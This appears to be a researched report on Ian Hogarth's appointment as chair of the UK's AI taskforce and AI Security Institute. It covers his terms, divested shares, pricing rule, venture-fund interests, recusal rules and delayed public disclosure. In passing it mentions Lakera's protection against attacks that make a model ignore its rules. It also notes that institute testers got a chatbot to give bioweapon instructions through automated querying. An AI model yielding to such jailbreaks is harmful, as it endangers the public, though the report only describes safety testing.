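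Parliament could not question Hogarth until he was in office. He was then a witness at the first public hearing of the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's inquiry into large language models. The inquiry was about the technology, so the hearing did not replace one on his suitability for the job.

### Days and pay

When the government announced the appointment, it did not say how many days Hogarth would work or what it would pay him, if anything. DSIT's register of his interests does not include this information either.

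The only official figure for Hogarth's time is in Murray's answer, which put the post at 10 days a year for the period from February to December 2025. The same answer listed Clifford at one day a week as the prime minister's adviser on AI opportunities, and Yoshua Bengio, who chaired an international report on AI safety, at 26 days a year. Ten days a year is enough to advise a director and question the institute's plans, but not to manage it. Hogarth must have worked far more than that in 2023, when he was hiring the first researchers and preparing for the summit.

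The 10-day figure also helps explain why ministers let him keep his other work. Very few people could live on a job that small, so a part-time chair from the technology industry was likely to have outside interests.

His pay is still unknown. The MP whose question Murray answered had asked for the annual remuneration of every direct appointee, but Murray's list did not include it. In reply to the same question, the business minister Kate Dearden gave both the pay and the days of her ministry's appointees, such as £850 a day for a co-chair of the Steel Council (Dearden (2025), in *Department for Business and Trade*). Direct appointees can also work unpaid, as Clifford did in 2024 when he led a review of AI policy, so Hogarth's role could be paid or unpaid.

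### The first term and its renewal

If both start dates in DSIT's register are right, Hogarth was chair for two days, from 12 to 14 June 2023, before his agreement on conflicts of interest took effect. But the 12th may be a date that officials later put on a form rather than the day he became chair.

Hogarth's term lasted exactly 18 months, which looks like a convention, since three other people on Murray's list had terms of the same length: the life sciences investment envoy, the executive chair of the Office for Life Sciences and the women in tech envoy. But it cannot be a strict limit for direct appointments, because David Willetts got two years as chair of the Regulatory Innovation Office, and one "life sciences champion" had been in his post since 2011.

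DSIT reappointed Hogarth from 12 December 2024, this time for just under a year. Labour had won the general election in July, so a minister from a different party had decided to keep him. This is some evidence that his original appointment was not merely a favour from Sunak's circle. The institute was also doing well by then, which gave the new government good reason not to disrupt it. TIME reported a month later that the institute had tested 16 models and won the respect of the AI industry.

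But speed was no longer a reason to fill the post without advertising it. The summit had taken place more than a year earlier, and officials had known since June 2023 when the term would end. They had plenty of time to advertise, and Hogarth could have applied. DSIT has not said whether it considered this.

### Who has chaired the institute since December 2025

The second term was due to end on 9 December 2025, and official sources after that date seem to contradict each other. Nine days later, Murray listed Hogarth's post among the "appointments that have now ended". Adam Beaumont, the institute's director at the time, did not mention a chair in *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025). A reader of only these two documents would conclude that Hogarth had left.

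Hogarth almost certainly had not left the post of chair, or at least not for long. The AI Security Institute's own *About* page calls him "our Chair" and names Jade Leung as vice-chair and Henry de Zoete as director. Leung became vice-chair only on 23 September 2026, so someone updated the page after that date and kept Hogarth as chair. De Zoete and Beaumont did not replace him, because the director has a separate job, running the institute from day to day.

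Murray's list also contains at least one clear mistake. It showed Clifford as still advising the prime minister in December 2025, although he had left at the end of July, according to *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* (Markson, 2025). Whoever compiled the list may have copied the end dates from old records without checking for later changes. In that case, DSIT could have extended Hogarth's term before it ran out and left the extension off the list. The term may also have lapsed, with ministers reappointing him later.

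The government has published no notice of a third term, so nobody outside it can say when the term began, when it will end or how many days he now works. It is also unclear which minister he answers to. DSIT, which appointed him, no longer exists, but the institute's website still lists it as the parent ministry.

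## The shares he agreed to sell

Under his agreement with the permanent secretary, Hogarth could not hold investments directly related to the taskforce's work. DSIT judged that this rule covered four of his holdings: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. According to the UK government's register of his interests, he has sold his shares in the first three and made a separate arrangement for Stability AI. He also sold his shares in a fifth company, Faculty, although DSIT had judged that the rule did not cover it.

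His promise in June 2023 was narrower than some of the press coverage suggested. Tech Monitor reported that he "will divest his AI interests" and that he had agreed to do so before taking over. The government had announced only that he would sell personal holdings in companies building foundation models or safety tools for them, a small part of his portfolio. It had also said that measures to deal with his conflicts of interest would apply from the start of his role, but not that he would have sold these holdings by then.

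### What the four companies did

Anthropic was the holding most exposed to the taskforce's decisions. It had launched Claude in March 2023, and in May it raised more money, which it said it would use to expand its product and research teams. It was also one of the three companies that had promised early access to their models, so the taskforce's findings could win or lose it customers. Testing can also help the company directly, because experts do it at public expense. According to The Indian Express, the institute's researchers have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have tested, including Claude, and they report the gaps to the companies so that they can be fixed.

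A later official judgement supports the view that Anthropic had something to gain from government policy. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (Acoba), which vetted former ministers' new jobs, considered Rishi Sunak's plan to become a senior adviser to the company. In its *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*, the committee did not think anyone could reasonably see the job as a reward for his decisions in office. But it noted that he had introduced policies that might seem "beneficial to a company such as Anthropic, directly or indirectly". The taskforce was among his best-known AI initiatives, so the remark probably applies to it.

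Conjecture was a London start-up that researched alignment and wanted to build AI systems whose reasoning people could follow. The taskforce had a budget for safety research, and a grant or contract would have meant far more to a company this small than to Anthropic. Other funders might also have backed Conjecture if government researchers had treated its approach as promising. DSIT has not said whether it regarded Conjecture as a builder of models or of safety tools.

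Lakera, a Swiss company, was developing software to protect language models from attacks, such as instructions designed to make a model ignore its rules. The taskforce could affect Lakera's sales by choosing which weaknesses to study and publish. In 2026, for instance, the institute's testers showed a reporter how they could get a chatbot to give instructions for making a biological weapon by sending it thousands of automated questions. Findings like this give businesses a reason to buy protective software. Hogarth's holdings could therefore give him conflicting interests, because a report that embarrassed Anthropic might have helped Lakera.

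Stability AI, the London company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, also began releasing language models in April 2023. Ministers wanted British-built models, so the company was an obvious candidate for public computing power or a pilot contract. It also published many of its models for anyone to download and run. If the taskforce had advised ministers that this was too dangerous, Stability AI would have lost more than competitors that kept their models on their own computers.

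### What he sold, and when

DSIT has not published the dates of the sales, the buyers' names or the size of any stake. It is unlikely to release the sizes. When someone requested the interest declarations of Matt Clifford and the investor Saul Klein, who also held a post connected with the ministry, officials treated the value of an individual's shareholdings as personal data exempt from disclosure (DSIT, *Response*, 2024).

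Hogarth had sold the shares by February 2025, when DSIT last updated the register. He had probably sold them by October 2024, when DSIT first published it, because the UK government gave his reappointment as the only reason for the February update. He could therefore have sold them all within weeks, or still owned some for up to 16 months while he chaired the taskforce and then the institute.

The difference matters most for Anthropic. Nobody outside government can tell whether Hogarth still held shares in the company during the talks over access to its models in the summer of 2023.

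The Faculty sale went further than DSIT required. Faculty is a London company that builds AI systems for clients, including public bodies. DSIT has not explained why it considered the company out of scope, but it was probably because Faculty mainly applied AI to clients' problems and was not known for training foundation models. Hogarth still had a good reason to sell, because the taskforce was supposed to deliver AI pilots in public services, the kind of work Faculty does.

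DSIT used a different scope in 2025 for Clifford's post as the prime minister's adviser on AI opportunities. The terms, reproduced in DSIT's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests*, covered companies that develop and deploy AI applications, and he had to try to sell his own Faculty shares. The two posts were different, so this does not prove that DSIT was wrong about Hogarth, but it shows that whether a company counted as a conflict depended on how officials defined the job. In June 2023 the UK government promised regular checks as the taskforce's work changed. It has not disclosed whether those checks ever added a company to Hogarth's list.

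For Stability AI, the exception among the four, DSIT states only that Hogarth "has made arrangements" so that he will receive "no personal financial gain from his shareholding". The wording suggests he still owned the shares in some form, perhaps because he could not find a buyer or the company's rules made a transfer difficult. He might have promised the proceeds to a charity or handed the shares to someone else to hold.

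It is also unclear what counts as a gain. If Hogarth gave up all payment for the shares, he had no money at stake in the company. If he gave up only the profit and could still recover what he had paid for them, he still had a financial reason to want Stability AI to survive. DSIT could clarify this publicly without revealing how much the shares were worth.

### The June 2023 price

For each sale, Hogarth received what the shares had been worth in June 2023, when he became chair, rather than the market price on the day. DSIT said this was to ensure that he got no economic benefit from anything that happened after his appointment.

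None of these companies was listed on a stock exchange in 2023, so the shares had no public price and someone had to work out what they were worth. DSIT has not published the method, but it may have been similar to the one in Clifford's terms. DSIT told him that the price could come from the company's most recent valuation. If the company had not been valued in the past 12 months, he and the company would determine the price, and he would discuss it with officials.

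If Hogarth's terms were similar, his Anthropic shares would have been easy to price, because the company had completed a funding round three weeks before he took the post. Shares in a small start-up that had not raised money recently would have been harder to price, and Hogarth would have had a say in the price.

Anthropic did not disclose its valuation in that round (SiliconANGLE, 2023). The Information had reported in March that investors valued the company at $4.1 billion before the new investment. *Anthropic stock*, a page on Forge, a marketplace for shares in private companies, lists a valuation of $4.55 billion after the investment and a price of $11.23 a share on 23 May 2023. The two valuations are consistent, since the round raised about $450 million.

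### What a £10,000 stake would have become

Suppose an investor owned £10,000 of Anthropic shares at the May 2023 valuation. The simplest way to estimate the stake's later value is to assume it grew in line with the value of the whole company. This ignores tax, changes in the exchange rate, and dilution, which happens when a company issues new shares to raise money or pay staff, so that each existing share represents a smaller part of the business.

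By September 2025 Anthropic was worth $183 billion, according to GIC's *Anthropic raises 13B Series F at 183B post money valuation* (2025). That is about 40 times the 2023 figure, so the stake would have been worth about £402,000. On 3 December 2026, two weeks after Anthropic went public, its market value reached roughly $1.63 trillion, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*, and the stake would have been worth about £3.6 million. Under the pricing rule, the investor would have received £10,000 whatever the date of the sale.

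Anthropic issued so many new shares that dilution makes a big difference, so the price of a single share is a better guide to what an early investor would have had. Anthropic split each share into ten in September 2026, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic：于9月17日对授权、发行及流通的A类股票和N类股票实施了10比1的股票拆分* (2026), so the latest price, $122.18 in December, corresponds to about $1,222 for a share bought in 2023.

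| Date | Anthropic's valuation | £10,000 stake, ignoring dilution | £10,000 stake, by share price | Received under the pricing rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | $4.55 billion | £10,000 | £10,000 | £10,000 |
| October 2023 | $14.55 billion | £32,000 | £26,700 | £10,000 |
| September 2025 | $183 billion | £402,000 | £126,000 | £10,000 |
| 3 December 2026 | $1.63 trillion | £3.58 million | £1.09 million | £10,000 |

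The value in the last row depends heavily on the day chosen. The shares had briefly traded at $73.85 on 25 November, and at that price the same stake would have been worth about £660,000.

Hogarth probably lost far more by having to sell the shares than he did through the pricing rule. The last funding-round price that Forge lists before October 2024 was $30 a share. If he had sold by then, his £10,000 stake would have fetched £26,700 at that price, so the rule would have cost him £16,700. Most of the gain he missed came later, and he would have missed it even if DSIT had let him sell at the full market price.

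This arithmetic also gives a rough idea of how large his real stake may have been. Anthropic floated at $83 a share, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). After allowing for the split, that is about 74 times the May 2023 price. NTV's lowest estimate of what he lost by selling was $10 million. To miss out on that much at the flotation price, he would have needed shares worth about $137,000 in 2023. That would fit his description of himself in the essay as a "small shareholder", but neither he nor DSIT has confirmed any figure.

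### How well the rule works

The rule's great advantage is that it takes away the whole of the later gain, so nobody has to decide why the shares went up. Anthropic's value rose mostly because its business grew, and it would be very hard to work out how much of the rise, if any, came from British policy. A chair with Hogarth's terms could not have made money from his Anthropic shares by favouring the company.

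He kept any profit he had made between buying the shares and June 2023. This seems fair, because he had no public power during that time. Taking the profit away would have punished him for investing well as a private citizen without improving his decisions as chair.

The rule does less to prevent conflicts of interest over possible losses. Clifford's terms set a maximum price, and Hogarth's rule must have worked similarly, whatever its exact wording, because no ordinary buyer would pay the June 2023 price for shares that had since fallen. If a stake worth £10,000 in June fell to £4,000 before he sold it, he would lose £6,000, but if it doubled he would gain nothing. Until the sale, he would still have a reason to avoid decisions that hurt the company.

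This reason would soon have weakened in Anthropic's case, because by late October 2023 its share price could have fallen by 60% without dropping below the June level. The problem would have been more serious for a start-up whose value had stayed flat, and it would have lasted until Hogarth found a buyer. Clifford had a target of six months, but DSIT has published no deadline for Hogarth.

Another weakness is that the buyer gets any later gain. Someone who bought the notional stake for £10,000 in late October 2023 would have owned shares worth £26,700 immediately, and more than £1 million if they kept them until December 2026. A seller who can choose the buyer can therefore do somebody a large favour, and might expect one in return. There is no evidence that Hogarth sold to anyone connected with him. The buyers may have been other shareholders, who often have the first right to buy when someone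 sells shares in a private company. DSIT could have removed the doubt by saying that officials had checked who the buyers were, but it has not said whether they did.

An investor's ties to a company also go beyond money. Someone who backed the founders early may like them, trust their judgement and want them to succeed, and will probably still feel that way after selling. Until the sale, a shareholder may also receive company news that outsiders do not. Hogarth agreed to stand aside from procurement decisions involving companies he had a financial interest in, but DSIT listed no similar duty for decisions about which models to test or what to publish. Those decisions mattered more to Anthropic than any likely contract for a public service pilot.

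### Other ways to deal with the shares

Selling everything at the market price on the first day would have been cleaner. Hogarth would have received the June 2023 value, no buyer would have got a bargain, and he would have had no shares in these companies while making decisions about them. The pricing rule gives him the same amount of money but more time to sell.

He probably needed that time. Selling shares in a private company may require the company's consent, and buyers who know that someone must sell quickly will offer less. DSIT could have insisted that he finish selling before he started, but that would have risked leaving the taskforce without a chair for much of the short period before the summit.

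A blind trust would have protected the public less than a sale. In a blind trust, an independent trustee manages someone's investments without telling the owner what they are. This works reasonably well for shares on a stock exchange, because the trustee can replace them and the owner soon no longer knows which companies to favour. But Hogarth would have known that Anthropic shares had gone into the trust and that the trustee might struggle to sell them, and he would still have gained from any rise in their value. The person appointed gives up much less with a blind trust, though, which could make it easier to recruit people who have a lot to lose.

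He could also have sold at the market price and given away everything above the June 2023 value. In the October 2023 example, he would have kept £10,000 and given away £16,700, and the buyer would have had no windfall. This would have been better than the rule DSIT used, as long as Hogarth did not choose who received the money. A chair who cares about AI safety might value a large gift to a favourite research charity nearly as much as keeping the money, so he would still have a reason to want the shares to rise. Paying the gain to the Treasury would have avoided this problem.

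## The business interests he kept

Hogarth's agreement with the permanent secretary let him continue his "normal business activities including his duties to Plural", the venture fund he had co-founded, while he chaired the taskforce. He also stayed on as chair of Phasecraft, which writes software for quantum computers, and as a director of several other companies. DSIT relied on rules about when he had to stand aside and what he had to keep secret, rather than requiring him to give up these roles.

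### His companies and his family's

As of February 2025, the UK government listed Hogarth as a director of six companies, including Plural UK Management. He and his co-founder, Taavet Hinrikus, each controlled 20% of Plural UK Management until an Estonian company took it over, apparently that same month, according to City AM's *AI Security Institute chair moves investment firm away from UK*. A management company normally employs the staff and collects fees, while the partners' share of any profits comes from the fund itself. Hogarth's share of the fund's profits therefore matters more for a conflict of interest than his stake in the management company, but it is not public.

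Another four were start-ups that Plural had backed. According to *Ian Hogarth*, a speaker profile from the technology conference Slush, Hogarth led Plural's investments in Unitary, which uses AI to detect harmful content online, and Proxima Fusion, a German company designing fusion power plants. The others were Phasecraft and Oriole Networks, which develops optical connections for AI data centres. As a director, Hogarth had a legal duty to act in the interests of these four companies, so he had closer ties to them than to a company in which he only held a few shares.

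The sixth, Hadash Limited, seems to be Hogarth's personal company. He has been its only officer since August 2018, according to Companies House's *HADASH LIMITED*. DSIT has not explained what the company does.

Hogarth's other shareholdings are mostly unknown. His professional profile, *Ian Hogarth*, mentions more than 100 start-ups that he backed as an angel investor between 2013 and 2021. He declared further holdings to the permanent secretary, but DSIT judged them unrelated to the institute's work, placed no restrictions on them and did not name them.

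DSIT's appointees must also declare relevant interests of close relatives. Hogarth's wife runs Supercritical, a carbon removal start-up, and has invested in other companies. DSIT judged those investments out of scope too, again without naming them.

### The rules he agreed to

Hogarth stood aside from procurement decisions about companies in which he had a financial interest. He also agreed not to share with his outside interests any non-public information he gained as chair.

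Under a separate rule for his work at Plural, he agreed to take no part in the fund's decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies "directly within scope" of the institute. He would also have no direct economic interest in such companies, unless DSIT regarded him as a "minority passive investor in a collective investment vehicle".

A collective investment vehicle is a pot of money that many people pay into and a manager invests for them. Suppose Hogarth had put £50,000 into a £100 million fund run by strangers, and the fund owned 5% of an AI company. If the company's value rose by £20 million, the fund would gain £1 million and his share would be £500. He could not tell the manager what to buy, and he would gain very little by favouring the company. It would be unreasonable to make him sell, and a stricter rule could disqualify people from public office for having an ordinary pension.

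It is less clear how the exception applies to Plural. As a general partner, Hogarth is not passive in the ordinary sense, because he helps to choose the investments. On this reading, if Plural bought into an in-scope company, he would have to stay out of the decision and give up his share of the profit from that company. But DSIT could argue that he became passive in relation to that company by staying out of the decision, in which case he could keep the profit. The first reading is more natural and protects the public better. DSIT has not said which it uses.

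Sarah Munby, then permanent secretary, wrote to the Communications and Digital Committee in October 2023 that she had gone through Hogarth's "direct and indirect holdings in detail". She said the measures for each holding depended on what the company did and how he held it. This suggests that officials considered his interests through Plural, but it does not show what they decided about them.

### How close Plural came to the institute's work

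Plural does not appear to have owned a developer of frontier models. Tech.eu, a news site that tracks European start-ups, counts 48 investments by the firm, 22 of them in Britain. Many have little to do with AI. Plural's *The missions* describes companies working on insurance, forestry, battery storage and fusion.

Several of its companies did use AI. Robin AI adapted the latest models to draft and negotiate contracts, and Teton was building an AI assistant for nurses. They were probably out of scope because they applied AI to particular jobs, but the taskforce's work could still affect them. In 2023 the taskforce was meant to bring AI into public services, and a tool for nurses is an obvious thing for a health service to try.

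Unitary came closer to safety work. Hogarth had agreed to sell his shares in companies making "safety tools" for foundation models, but Unitary screened videos that people posted online, so it was reasonable to treat it differently. It had more to gain from the work of another part of DSIT, which was responsible for the Online Safety Act. A law that makes platforms deal with harmful content gives them a reason to buy software that finds it. Hogarth's post gave him no formal role in that policy.

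Oriole Networks had a different connection, because it could one day sell equipment to a public computing facility. The taskforce was to help direct public money for a supercomputer, and the AI Security Institute now has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing facilities. Hogarth would have to stand aside if the institute were the buyer, but it is less clear whether the rule would cover general advice to ministers about what sort of computers Britain needs.

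### What happened to Helsing

Helsing, founded in 2021, makes AI software for the battlefield and, more recently, attack drones. Hogarth had named it in his essay as one of his angel investments. His partner at Plural, Khaled Helioui, also backed it in its first funding round, and wrote in *Why we invested in Helsing* that he was following Hogarth, who had been "involved since inception".

Hogarth probably kept his shares in Helsing. He was an investor two months before his appointment, and there is no public record of a sale. DSIT reported that he sold his Faculty shares voluntarily, and it would probably have reported a similar sale of Helsing shares. DSIT's register names the four holdings it considered in scope, and Helsing is not among them, so if he still had Helsing shares and declared them, officials must have judged them out of scope. His website still lists Helsing as an investment,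 but it also lists Anthropic, whose shares he has sold, so the listing does not show that he still holds Helsing shares.

Plural invested in Helsing while Hogarth was chair. Helsing (2024) named the fund among the investors in a €450 million round in July 2024, and Helsing (2025) named it among the existing investors who contributed to a further €600 million in June 2025. Plural also took part in a later $1.8 billion round that valued Helsing at $18 billion, according to White & Case, a law firm that advised two of the other investors.

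Plural probably owned only a small percentage of Helsing. Sifted, which covers European start-ups, listed Helsing's ten largest shareholders from a January 2025 company filing. Neither Plural nor Hogarth was among them, and the tenth owned 1.36%. A 1.36% stake was worth about €68 million at the previous summer's valuation of roughly €5 billion, so Plural's could still have been worth tens of millions.

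Plural's portfolio entry for Helsing lists Helioui, not Hogarth, as the partner responsible for the investment. Hogarth may still have taken part in decisions about it. His agreement with DSIT allowed this if Helsing was out of scope, and neither he nor Plural has said whether he did.

DSIT had a good argument for leaving Helsing out in 2023. The taskforce studied general-purpose models, while Helsing built specialised software for armed forces, which buy through defence ministries. The argument weakened somewhat in February 2025, when Helsing announced that it would develop models for its defence platform with Mistral, a French company that builds general-purpose AI, according to Cliffipedia's *Helsing (company)*. In the same month the institute took its new name and what Beaumont, its director later that year, called a "clearer, more focused remit" on security. Its research still concentrated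 on general-purpose models rather than battlefield software, so Helsing could reasonably have remained out of scope. But DSIT's promised regular checks were supposed to pick up this kind of change, and the department has not disclosed whether officials looked at Helsing again.

### Hypothetical case: a contract for a company Plural partly owns

Suppose the institute wants software that records everything an AI system does during a test, and Plural owns 10% of a start-up bidding for the contract. Winning would raise the start-up's value by £10 million and the value of Plural's stake by £1 million. If Plural's partners take 20% of the profits, a common share in venture capital, they would split £200,000.

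The rules cover this case fairly well. Hogarth has a financial interest in the bidder through Plural, so he must stand aside when the institute chooses a supplier. DSIT's summary of the procurement rule does not include the exception for passive investors. He also cannot tell the start-up what its rivals have offered. If DSIT considers the start-up directly in scope, he must stay out of any decision by Plural to increase or sell its stake.

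Even if the chair recuses himself, the officials choosing the supplier may know that his fund owns part of one bidder. They might favour it to please him, or reject it to avoid embarrassment. Having someone outside the institute check the decision would help. Contracts are easier to check than most of the institute's work because there are written bids to compare.

The rules would work less well if Hogarth had influenced the institute's plans before anyone considered a contract. He might sincerely argue at a strategy meeting that the institute should do more of the testing that needs this software. That would be hard to call a procurement decision, but it could be worth more to the start-up than one contract.

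### Hypothetical case: a test result that moves a whole sector

Suppose the institute finds an easy way to defeat the safeguards on every leading chatbot and plans to publish it in four weeks. Banks will probably delay buying products built on these chatbots. Plural's partners will decide next week whether to invest £10 million in a start-up that sells such a product to banks. DSIT considers the start-up out of scope because it does not build models or safety tools.

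The procurement rule does not apply because nobody is awarding a contract. Hogarth also does not have to stand aside at Plural, since the start-up is out of scope. He may not tell his partners about the finding, but DSIT's summary does not prohibit him from acting on it by voting against the investment. The full agreement or the code of conduct for public appointees may forbid him to use the finding at all. Insider dealing law would help little because it mainly covers publicly traded securities.

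Even an honest chair would be in a difficult position. Hogarth's partners would normally expect him to warn them about a bad investment, but his public duty requires him to say nothing. If he left a meeting without explanation, they might guess why. The safest course would be to stay out of all Plural's decisions about companies that depend on frontier models, which is more than the published rules require.

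At the institute, he could also help decide when to publish the finding, although it would affect several companies Plural already owned. Public bodies often treat an interest shared with a whole industry less strictly than an interest in one company, because otherwise very few people with relevant experience could serve. But a venture investor with many AI companies is more exposed to such news than someone with an ordinary pension.

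The institute sometimes has information that matters to investors. According to The Indian Express, it was the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos for safety testing. Mythos mattered to anyone who invested in software security. It is not known whether Hogarth saw the results before the institute published them. He probably saw more such material in 2023, when the post took up more of his time.

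### Whether he should have had to leave Plural

One argument for letting Hogarth stay at his venture fund is that few people would leave one for an unpaid post with an 18-month term. His profile describes the chair's job as "part-time and unpaid", though DSIT has not confirmed this. A partner who leaves a fund gives up his main job and perhaps his share of future profits, and the fund's investors may object if a founder goes.

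The government also wanted someone who still worked in the industry. An active investor hears what start-ups are building and which researchers might be willing to move, which would have helped a taskforce that had to hire quickly. This knowledge would have become less useful the longer he was away from Plural.

These arguments were stronger in 2023 than they are now. DSIT (2024) explained that ministers usually make direct appointments to "short-term, advisory roles", such as leading a review. Standing aside from a few decisions is sensible in a job that lasts six months, but Hogarth has been chair for more than three years. In that time, Plural has made new investments and AI has become important to many more businesses.

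The main argument against letting him stay is that he cannot forget what he learns. An investor who has seen what unreleased models can do may become less keen on a company whose product those models could soon replace, without consciously using any secret. DSIT recognised that such knowledge loses its value with time. When Michelle Donelan, the former technology secretary, wanted to join a consultancy, DSIT thought most of what she knew, including the technology of frontier models, had "moved on" after nine months out of office (*Advice letter Michelle Donelan advisor Fullbrook Strategies*). Hogarth has had no such gap, because he has worked at Plural throughout his time as chair.

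Outsiders also have to trust that Hogarth recuses himself when he should, because DSIT has not published a list of his recusals or said how many there have been. There is no evidence that he has broken the rules. In 2026, when Matt Clifford was chairing a public research funder while working for Anthropic, a parliamentary committee asked ministers how they prevented him from sharing valuable information, "intentional or otherwise", and whether some conflicts were too serious for recusal. His department had decided that recusal was enough, but Clifford resigned as chair within days of the challenge, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*.

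As a compromise between Hogarth's terms and making him leave Plural, DSIT could have let him keep his job there but barred him from decisions about any company that sold AI or depended heavily on it. This would have covered the second hypothetical case, and he could still have worked on fusion and quantum computing, which already took up a good part of his time as a director. But Plural would have lost his advice on AI, probably the subject he knew best, and it would have become harder to decide which companies the rule covered as more start-ups came to rely on AI.

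## What the public was told about his interests, and when

DSIT published a register of Hogarth's interests on 18 October 2024, sixteen months after he became chair and less than two months before his first term ended. Until then, people outside government had to rely on his own writing, the press and commercial databases to find out what he owned, and these sources could not show which holdings officials regarded as conflicts.

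### From the essay to the summit

Hogarth made the first disclosure himself, by naming Anthropic and Helsing in his April 2023 essay. When the UK government announced his appointment in June, it named no companies and described the shares he would sell only by type of business. Readers of the essay could work out that these included his Anthropic shares, but they could only guess about Helsing and could not tell what other measures he had agreed to.

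A press report in mid-September 2023 supplied some of the missing information. It listed four of Hogarth's investments but did not include Lakera or Stability AI, two of the four companies that DSIT had judged to be in scope.

| Company | Hogarth's essay, April 2023 | Press report, September 2023 | DSIT's register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Named | Named | In scope, sold |
| Helsing | Named | Named | Not mentioned |
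| Conjecture | Not named | Named | In scope, sold |
| Faculty | Not named | Named | Out of scope, sold anyway |
| Lakera | Not named | Not named | In scope, sold |
| Stability AI | Not named | Not named | In scope, separate arrangement |

On 12 September 2023 Hogarth gave evidence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee. Its chair, Baroness Stowell, asked how he was managing his conflicts of interest. According to the UK Parliament transcript, she was particularly interested in "the business that is still investing" in start-ups, presumably Plural. Hogarth replied that he and the permanent secretary, Sarah Munby, had gone through every investment he had made, worked out which fell within the taskforce's scope and agreed measures such as divestments. He saw "some definite lunacy" in taking an unpaid job and then giving up valuable shares. That remark is the most direct public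 evidence that he received no salary. He named no companies in this exchange and did not explain what would happen when Plural wanted to invest in AI.

Another witness, Ben Brooks of Stability AI, told the peers that his company particularly welcomed Hogarth's appointment. Nothing suggests this was improper, and Brooks used the same answer to complain that ministers were neglecting smaller, open models. But Hogarth had invested in Stability AI, a fact relevant to judging Brooks's praise, and DSIT had not yet disclosed it.

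Stowell suggested that DSIT publish the steps it had taken, to protect Hogarth "as much as anybody else". Hogarth welcomed the idea, but said the companies' handling of the sales was "a reason for waiting until it is all done". So at least some of the sales were probably unfinished three months after he took the post.

Ten days later Stowell wrote to Munby for more information. In a letter to the Communications and Digital Committee on 19 October, Munby said that she and Hogarth had signed a joint statement of the measures, but that it was "commercially sensitive" and should not be made public. She summarised her approach instead, but named no companies and gave no deadline for any sales. She also wrote that they "are putting in place" the measures, although the government had said in June that these would take effect from the start of his role. The two statements could both be true if Hogarth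 stood aside from certain decisions from the first day while the sales took longer, but readers could not tell which safeguards were already working. The committee published the letter on 26 October, six days before the Bletchley summit opened.

The Citizens, a journalistic non-profit, asked DSIT what the department's conflicts policy meant in practice for taskforce members. It reported in Byline Times' *Inside the UK’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* that DSIT had not responded.

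### What the peers concluded

The committee discussed the matter with Munby in private and published its findings in February 2024 in the House of Lords report *Large Language Models and Generative AI*. It found no suggestion of a link between Hogarth's investments, his appointment and later changes in government policy. It praised Hogarth for accepting a financial loss and was reassured by how seriously the government treated conflicts of interest.

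The parliamentary committee was less satisfied with what the public had been able to see. The government had set no deadline for confirming that the measures were complete and, in the committee's view, had published too little about what kinds of measures they were. Eight months into Hogarth's term, the committee still had no official list of his interests to cite. To show that he had invested in the field he was now overseeing, it cited his personal website and an entry for Conjecture on Crunchbase, a commercial database of start-ups.

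The peers recommended that, for prominent AI posts, the government publish "high-level information" about the measures and confirm within six months of the appointment that they were complete. In Hogarth's case, the confirmation would have been due by mid-December 2023. The recommendation was modest, since it did not require the government to name the companies or say how much he owned.

The government replied in May 2024. In the passage on conflicts that Computer Weekly quoted, it said everyone joining the institute's research unit had to declare any conflicts of interest. But Hogarth had already declared his interests to officials, and the peers wanted the public to know what officials had done about them.

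### Why the register appeared when it did

DSIT gave no reason for publishing Hogarth's interests in October 2024. The most likely explanation is a freedom-of-information request about Clifford and Klein, both of whom owned shares in Faculty. DSIT answered the request, dated 12 September, on 10 October, saying that it recognised the "wider public interest" in Clifford's declaration and had published it that day. Four days later DSIT opened a web page for its appointees' registers, and on 18 October it added Hogarth's. Having published Clifford's interests, officials would have found it hard to justify keeping those of the institute's chair private.

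Other pressures may have contributed. Labour had taken office in July and had less reason to defend the previous government's habits. In 2024 the government also published the interests of Simon Blagden, a Conservative donor who had headed the broadband agency Building Digital UK, after reports by the newsletter Democracy for Sale. Or Hogarth may have finished selling, the condition he had suggested to the peers, although DSIT did not mention this.

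The register also gave the dates of his term. Krupa and Hersey (2024) reported them the same day for MLex, a regulatory news service, in *Appointment of UK AI safety institute's chief due to end in December*. They wrote that his departure could disrupt the institute's work.

On 21 November, in the Lords debate on her committee's report (Hansard, *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*, 2024), Stowell welcomed the publication of senior figures' conflicts, which she said "sets a really good example to everyone else", but did not mention how long it had taken.

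### Whether DSIT had to publish

It is hard to say whether DSIT broke a rule by waiting, because the government's rules for direct appointees were inconsistent. The government's *Code of Conduct for Board Members of Public Bodies June 2019* requires non-executive board members of public bodies to "declare publicly" any private interests that might conflict with their duties, as quoted in Democracy for Sale's *Starmer’s top AI advisor did not declare role at Hakluyt AI investment*. They usually do this in the public body's own register.

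The taskforce was a team inside a ministry and had no such board for Hogarth to sit on. DSIT nevertheless applies the Code to its direct appointees, and a UK government policy paper on direct appointments also requires them to follow it. But according to the same paper, these appointees provide their declarations "in confidence". DSIT seems to have taken a similar view in 2023. Even when the UK government introduced Hogarth's register, it said the Code required appointees to "declare" their interests and left out the word "publicly".

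If the Code applied in full, the public should have seen Hogarth's interests long before October 2024. If his declaration was confidential, the register was a voluntary improvement. DSIT has not said which position it took. In either case, DSIT was mainly responsible for the delay, because Hogarth had declared his investments to Munby and only DSIT could publish its agreement with him.

Confidentiality makes more sense for people who only give advice. The policy paper assumes that direct appointees only advise, because ministries may not delegate executive authority to them. But the government had promised Hogarth's taskforce "delegated authority", and a chair with that much influence needed more public scrutiny than someone who advises a minister for a few days a year.

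Before a ministry makes a direct appointment, the UK government's *Updated Desk Note on Direct Ministerial Appointments* also requires a senior official to be satisfied that there is no actual conflict of interest and that any perceived conflicts "have been mitigated appropriately". In prominent cases, that official is the permanent secretary. The check is a real safeguard, but it takes place entirely inside the ministry.

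The rules are stricter for non-executive members of a ministry's own board. The UK government's *Non-executive board member declaration of interests process* cites a requirement to publish their relevant interests in the annual report. DSIT's report for the year to March 2024 listed Klein's interests, so the public could read about his investments, while Hogarth's stayed private.

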